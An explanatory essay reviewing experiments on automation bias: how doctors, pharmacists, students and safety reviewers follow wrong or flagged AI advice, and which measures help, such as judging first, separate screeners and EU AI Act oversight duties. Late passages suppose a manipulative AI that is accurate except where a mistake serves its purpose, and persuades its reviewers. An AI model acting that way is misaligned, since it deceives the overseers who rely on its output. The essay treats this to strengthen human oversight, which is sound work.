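We can measure how much weight a reviewer gives the AI's advice only if she states her own estimate before seeing it. If all we know is that she answered 52% after reading the AI's 80%, she might have started at 52% and ignored it (a weight of 0), at 40% (0.30), or at 24% (0.50). Asking her afterward is unreliable, because people are bad at remembering what they thought before they learned something. An experiment with a separate group that sees no advice can estimate the average effect, but not how much any one reviewer relied on the AI.

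Weight of advice is closely related to residual influence (R). If doctors start at an estimate of 40%, the AI advises 80%, and they move on average to 60% without the flag and to 52% with it, their weights of advice are 0.50 and 0.30, so R is 0.30/0.50, or 60%. However, an R of 0 is the right target only if the flagged advice is worthless.

People usually give advice too little weight. Treffenstädt calls this one of the most robust findings in the field, and *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) describes the same pattern with AI. Participants in its experiment, and radiologists in an earlier one, still gave some weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

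People give bad advice too much weight. In four experiments, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2017), in *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, told people that the advice they were about to see was useless. Their judgments still moved toward it, even after the researchers accounted for people who used the advice on purpose. The researchers attribute this to anchoring, which affected people equally whether the advice was good or bad. If reviewers behave the same way, a flag will make them deliberately rely less on an output, but the output will still influence them involuntarily.

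### How far do professionals follow wrong advice?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. These figures compare wrong suggestions with right ones, so part of the gap may reflect help from the right suggestions. The radiologists also were not warned that the product made mistakes.

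Training does not remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. This group's diagnostic scores were 14 percentage points lower than the other group's (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three affected cases, the drop in those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the flawed advice left physicians worse off than no advice.

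Other experiments found smaller effects. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong feedback lowered accuracy by 4.3% among radiographers and 9.6% among students. Outside medicine, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared professional tutors with laypeople on questions about teaching. When the AI suggested a wrong answer without explaining it, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and laypeople 76%. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for a wrong answer, while laypeople's fell by about 21%. Expertise therefore seems to help, but how much varies greatly with the task and the professional's experience.

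A reviewer can also judge the evidence correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, residents read breast images alongside an AI's estimate of cancer risk. When the estimate was wrong but the residents still classified the case correctly, they changed their plan for the patient to follow the AI in 19.4% of cases. An experiment that recorded only their classifications would have missed this.

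For the other reviewers, the evidence is mostly indirect. In three Dutch experiments published in 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc studied how people respond to advice on public service decisions. They found no sign that people, including civil servants in one experiment, followed advice more when it came from an algorithm than when the same advice came from a human expert. This suggests that officials don't defer to machines more than to human experts, but it doesn't show that they can discount a flagged output. The best evidence on possibly manipulative output comes from members of the public who talked with a campaign chatbot. Explicitly disclosing the chatbot's intent left about half of its influence in place. A trained safety reviewer might discount more of the influence, but might also face a much more capable persuader.

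### Do warnings and confidence scores help?

*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few experiments on professionals that vary the flag itself. Thirty American pharmacists checked whether photographs of pills matched the prescription, 100 times with AI help and 100 times without. Half of them saw only the AI's assessment of the pill, while the other half also saw a chart of how confident it was. The table shows how often the pharmacists made the correct decision.

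| What the AI did | No AI | AI without confidence chart | AI with confidence chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the right pill | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Rejected the right pill (error) | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Rejected the wrong pill | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Approved the wrong pill (error) | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

When the AI wrongly rejected a pill, R with the chart was (94.6 − 86.2) / (94.6 − 81.2), or about 63%. Lester and colleagues also conclude that the chart protected pharmacists against the most dangerous error, approving the wrong pill on the AI's advice. But each pharmacist saw only two such cases, so the comparison is between 25 correct decisions out of 30 (83.3%) and 23 out of 30 (76.7%). A difference of two decisions is far too small to show that the chart helped.

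The chart also made pharmacists less willing to accept correct approvals. Based on the published rates, pharmacists with the chart missed about 1.2 wrong pills and rejected about 5.7 right ones per 100 checks, compared with 2.3 and 3.5 without it. The chart therefore led to slightly more errors overall but fewer that could poison someone, which is probably worthwhile in a pharmacy.

*Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 28 clinicians diagnosed breast ultrasound images with an AI that was right 81% of the time. When the AI reported low confidence, they trusted and agreed with it less and took longer, which is how a flag should work. When it reported high confidence, they relied on it too much and became less accurate. However, the researchers did not assign the confidence scores at random. Images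 that were hard for the AI were probably also hard for the clinicians, who might have slowed down anyway.

Warnings that apply to everything an AI produces have worked less well. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, clinicians reading chest X-rays followed wrong advice even after hearing that the system was unreliable. In *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025), participants classified images of geometric shapes with an AI that became less accurate partway through. Some were asked to stay skeptical and review each piece of advice. According to a summary from the researchers' center, TRR 318, this instruction did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it. The participants had no professional knowledge to draw on for this task.

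A short lesson can have the same drawback. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 Estonian high school students eight math puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Nineteen students first spent about four minutes reading a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The other 17 read only a brief introduction.

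Students who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers, compared with 55.9% in the control group, which is not a significant difference. They rejected 36.8% of the correct answers, significantly more than the control group's 19.1%. On average, each student who had read the lesson accepted 0.3 fewer wrong answers and 0.7 fewer correct ones. The study had so few students that the lesson could still have reduced overreliance considerably. The lesson may also have been a poor one, since students who read it didn't report learning significantly more about ChatGPT's limitations than the control group did. In contrast, *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) found that an AI literacy lesson improved how students managed their use of a language model in a science task.

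A warning that lowers trust in every output does not help a reviewer tell good outputs from bad ones. She needs information about the particular case. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text reduced overreliance by explaining that the AI did worse on unfamiliar data, which told people when to be careful. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that people rely less on a wrong answer if it begins with words such as "I'm not sure, but," although the effect depends on the phrasing. A reviewer gets no such warning when the AI states a wrong answer confidently.

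An explanation of the AI's reasoning could serve as a flag for each case, but reviewers may not use it that way. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate. Some clinicians also saw images highlighting what the model had relied on, which could have revealed the bias. In the original paper, the biased advice lowered accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without the highlighting and by 9.1 with it, so about four fifths of the harm remained.

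### Does it help to judge first and see the AI second?

A reviewer who records her own view first can compare it with the AI's output. *Designing AI-Based Work Processes*, by Yin and colleagues, tested this order with physicians who thought aloud as they made diagnoses. They were most accurate when they got the AI's advice after making their own diagnosis, less accurate when they got it with the patient's information, and least accurate with no AI advice. Those who made their own diagnosis first examined the patient's information more thoroughly and were better at telling correct advice from incorrect.

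But committing to an answer can also make people defend it. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists' Trust* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) calls the evidence on timing mixed and contrasts Yin's results with an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues. In that experiment, veterinary radiologists did better when they saw the AI's findings from the start. Those who had to answer first rarely changed their minds and found the AI less useful.

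*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, by Everett, Bunning and colleagues, had 70 American physicians see an AI's opinion either before or after giving their own. All were told that the AI could make mistakes. Physicians averaged 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they gave their own opinion first, and 85% when they saw the AI's first. The two orders did not differ significantly overall, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better (95% interval 1.1 to 16).

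These results are easier to reconcile if the best order depends on how good the AI is. The AI in Everett's trial scored 87% on its own, much better than the physicians did, and nobody had planted errors in its advice, so relying on it more was likely to raise their scores. Judging first should be more valuable when an output has been flagged, because that output is less likely to be right. This is a prediction, since no trial has yet compared the two orders for flagged and unflagged outputs.

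Everett and colleagues also found that the physician could influence the AI. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when she had entered them beforehand, and 3% of the time when the AI answered first. A reviewer who wants an independent second opinion should therefore write down her answer without showing it to the AI, which may otherwise repeat it.

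People may abandon even an independent first judgment after seeing a persuasive AI answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources, rated whether each source supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

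In 48 cases, a physician was right at first and the AI was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought none of the sources supported the AI, but in only 8 of the 23 where they thought at least one did. The researchers did not assign supportive sources at random, and physicians who found the AI's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously. Still, the result suggests that writing down an answer offers little protection once a reviewer believes she has found evidence against it.

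### Making reviewers stop and think

Designers can also make people pause before accepting an AI's suggestion. In a 2021 experiment with 199 people, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested "cognitive forcing," which included making people wait for the AI's suggestion, request it, or decide before seeing it. People followed wrong suggestions less often than when suggestions simply came with explanations, but they still followed some. They liked the most effective designs least, which matters if busy professionals can refuse to use the tool. The participants were online workers choosing healthier ingredients for meals, so this is only indirect evidence about doctors or moderators.

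Extra time does not necessarily improve judgment. In Puppart and Aru's experiment, students who took longer over the puzzles accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more correct ones. These results are correlational, and students who took longer may differ from the others in other ways, but the results are consistent with the idea that a pause makes people more doubtful of all answers. A prompt probably needs to give the reviewer a specific task, as instructions to consider the opposite do. A doctor could list which findings would be hard to explain if the AI were right, and a safety reviewer could check whether the code does anything that the model's explanation leaves out.

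Professionals may not see the need for such prompts. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes real estate agents whose valuations followed an arbitrary listing price as closely as students' did, though most of the agents denied that it had affected them. It also describes an experiment with law school admission questions in which people who knew more about AI were more confident in their performance but judged it less accurately. An overseer's belief that she is judging an AI output independently is therefore poor evidence that she is.

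### Late disclosure and separate reviewers

Forensic scientists face a similar problem when they learn things about a case that could distort how they read the physical evidence. In a small experiment published in 2006, Itiel Dror, David Charlton and Ailsa Péron gave each of five fingerprint examiners a pair of prints that the examiner had declared a match years earlier. The researchers told the examiners that the pair came from a notorious case in which the FBI had wrongly linked an American lawyer to the Madrid train bombings. Four of the five no longer called the prints a match.

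Dror and others have since proposed a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. Before looking at the suspect's print, an examiner analyzes the print from the crime scene and records which features she can see and how sure she is. She can revise this analysis afterward, but only within limits, and she must record what changed. Information she doesn't need, such as whether the suspect has confessed, comes later or not at all.

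An organization could handle flagged AI outputs in the same way. A doctor would read the scan and record her diagnosis, then see which regions the AI marked, and only then see its conclusion and confidence. The record would show at which step she changed her mind. Support for this procedure comes mainly from experiments showing that context biases examiners and from studies of when to show people AI output, such as Yin's. We lack direct evidence that the whole sequence makes reviewers of AI outputs more accurate.

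It also assumes that the reviewer can examine something other than the output. A safety reviewer can read a model's code before reading its explanation of the code, but a moderator deciding whether a chatbot's message is manipulative has only the message, and reading it exposes her to any manipulation in it. She could write down her view of the subject beforehand and check later whether it has changed, but this would reveal an influence without preventing it.

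In such cases, an organization could have one person screen the output and another make the decision. American prosecutors similarly use a separate "filter team" to remove confidential communications with lawyers from seized documents. As with filtering posts before anyone sees them, the person who decides then has nothing to disregard. A case that Dror and Greg Hampikian published in 2011 illustrates the possible benefit. Two DNA analysts who knew that an accomplice had implicated a suspect concluded that his DNA could be in a mixed sample. Of 17 analysts who received the same data without being told about the accomplice, one agreed, four found the data inconclusive and 12 excluded him. The analysts worked in different laboratories, so knowing about the accomplice may not account for the whole difference.

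Separation moves the problem to the screener, who could be manipulated into passing on a slanted summary. But she has less at stake in the final decision, and an organization can limit her to marking passages or extracting facts that someone else can check. Clinicians in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) had fewer concerns about an AI that summarized information than about one that recommended treatments. One surgical resident thought doctors "start to anchor on the AI unconsciously." However, some clinicians pointed out that a summary can also be incomplete or misleading, and a reader who sees only the summary cannot tell what is missing.

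### What does holding back the output cost?

One objection to all of these measures is that a flagged output may contain what the reviewer needs. In Chanda's experiment, the AI's answers led physicians to correct 110 mistakes and abandon 23 correct answers. Withholding the AI would have prevented the 23 errors but left the 110 mistakes uncorrected.

The same data give a rough idea of how unreliable an AI has to be before it is better to withhold its answer. When the physician was wrong and the AI right, she adopted its answer 64.3% of the time. When she was right and the AI wrong, she gave up her own answer 35.4% of the time. Let p be the probability that the AI is the one who is right in such a disagreement. Showing the answer then prevents more errors than it causes if:

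0.643 × p > 0.354 × (1 − p)

This holds whenever p is above about 36%, so an AI that is wrong in most of these disagreements could still be worth showing. The threshold rises to about 46% for answers that seemed to have a supporting source, because physicians resisted them much less. These thresholds count every error equally and rest on only 48 cases in which the physician was right and the AI wrong. The physicians also didn't know of any flag on particular answers, and a flag would change both rates.

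The calculation does not apply to output that may be manipulative. An honest but unreliable AI makes errors that are largely unrelated to what the reviewer will fall for. A manipulative one could be right almost every time and wrong only where a mistake serves its purpose, so its average accuracy would be a poor measure of how dangerous its output is to read. Withholding or screening such output is easier to justify, even if the reviewer loses some useful information.

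In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested whether vaguer advice would leave physicians freer to think for themselves. They asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The cases were unusually hard, and the AI was often wrong. Each physician saw either one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or a list of options to avoid. An expert panel had rated every possible choice in advance.

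| What physicians saw | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if they had always followed the AI |
|---|---|---|
| No AI advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those given options to avoid, although the recommendation was usually poor. They chose the recommended treatment more often than unaided physicians did, whether it was good or bad, which looks like automation bias. But when it was bad, they often gave it partial weight by choosing a neighboring treatment, such as slightly more fluid, and these choices were much more likely to be optimal than those further away.

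This is good evidence that showing people a list of possibilities instead of the AI's conclusion doesn't necessarily protect them. It is weaker evidence against withholding the output altogether, because no form of advice led to significantly better or worse decisions than no advice. A single recommendation came closest to a significant difference (p = 0.077).

Delaying the output avoids most of this dilemma, since the reviewer eventually sees everything. The main drawback is the added time. In Everett's trial, physicians took 688 seconds per case when they judged first and 631 when they saw the AI's output first, though the difference was not significant. An extra minute matters little for a difficult diagnosis, but it adds up for a moderator who reviews hundreds of posts a day. An organization with limited staff might therefore require reviewers to judge first only for flagged outputs and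 a random sample of the rest.

### What EU law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable overseers to "remain aware" of what the Act calls automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output, especially when it recommends decisions that people then make. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to use that output, override it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, organizations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

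The amendment that gave providers more time to mark AI output also postponed these duties. For the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, the start date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, which covers most diagnostic software, it moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard on its own. The physicians in Pakistan had 20 hours of training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and planted errors still lowered their scores. A provider that read Article 14 as a duty to warn users about automation bias would be choosing one of the least promising remedies. But the article allows better ones, because a system that has the doctor enter her diagnosis before it shows its own also helps her interpret the output and override it.

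Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for police and border authorities, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified it. Separation matters because a second reviewer who knows that the first has approved the match must discount that reviewer's opinion as well as the system's.

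The Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers can discount a wrong output. An organization could measure this by recording reviewers' judgments before they see the AI output and occasionally inserting cases with known errors, much as airports project images of fake weapons into luggage scans to test screeners. This would show how much weight reviewers give to good and bad outputs, with and without a flag. If they gave bad outputs nearly as much weight as good ones, the organization could change the procedure.
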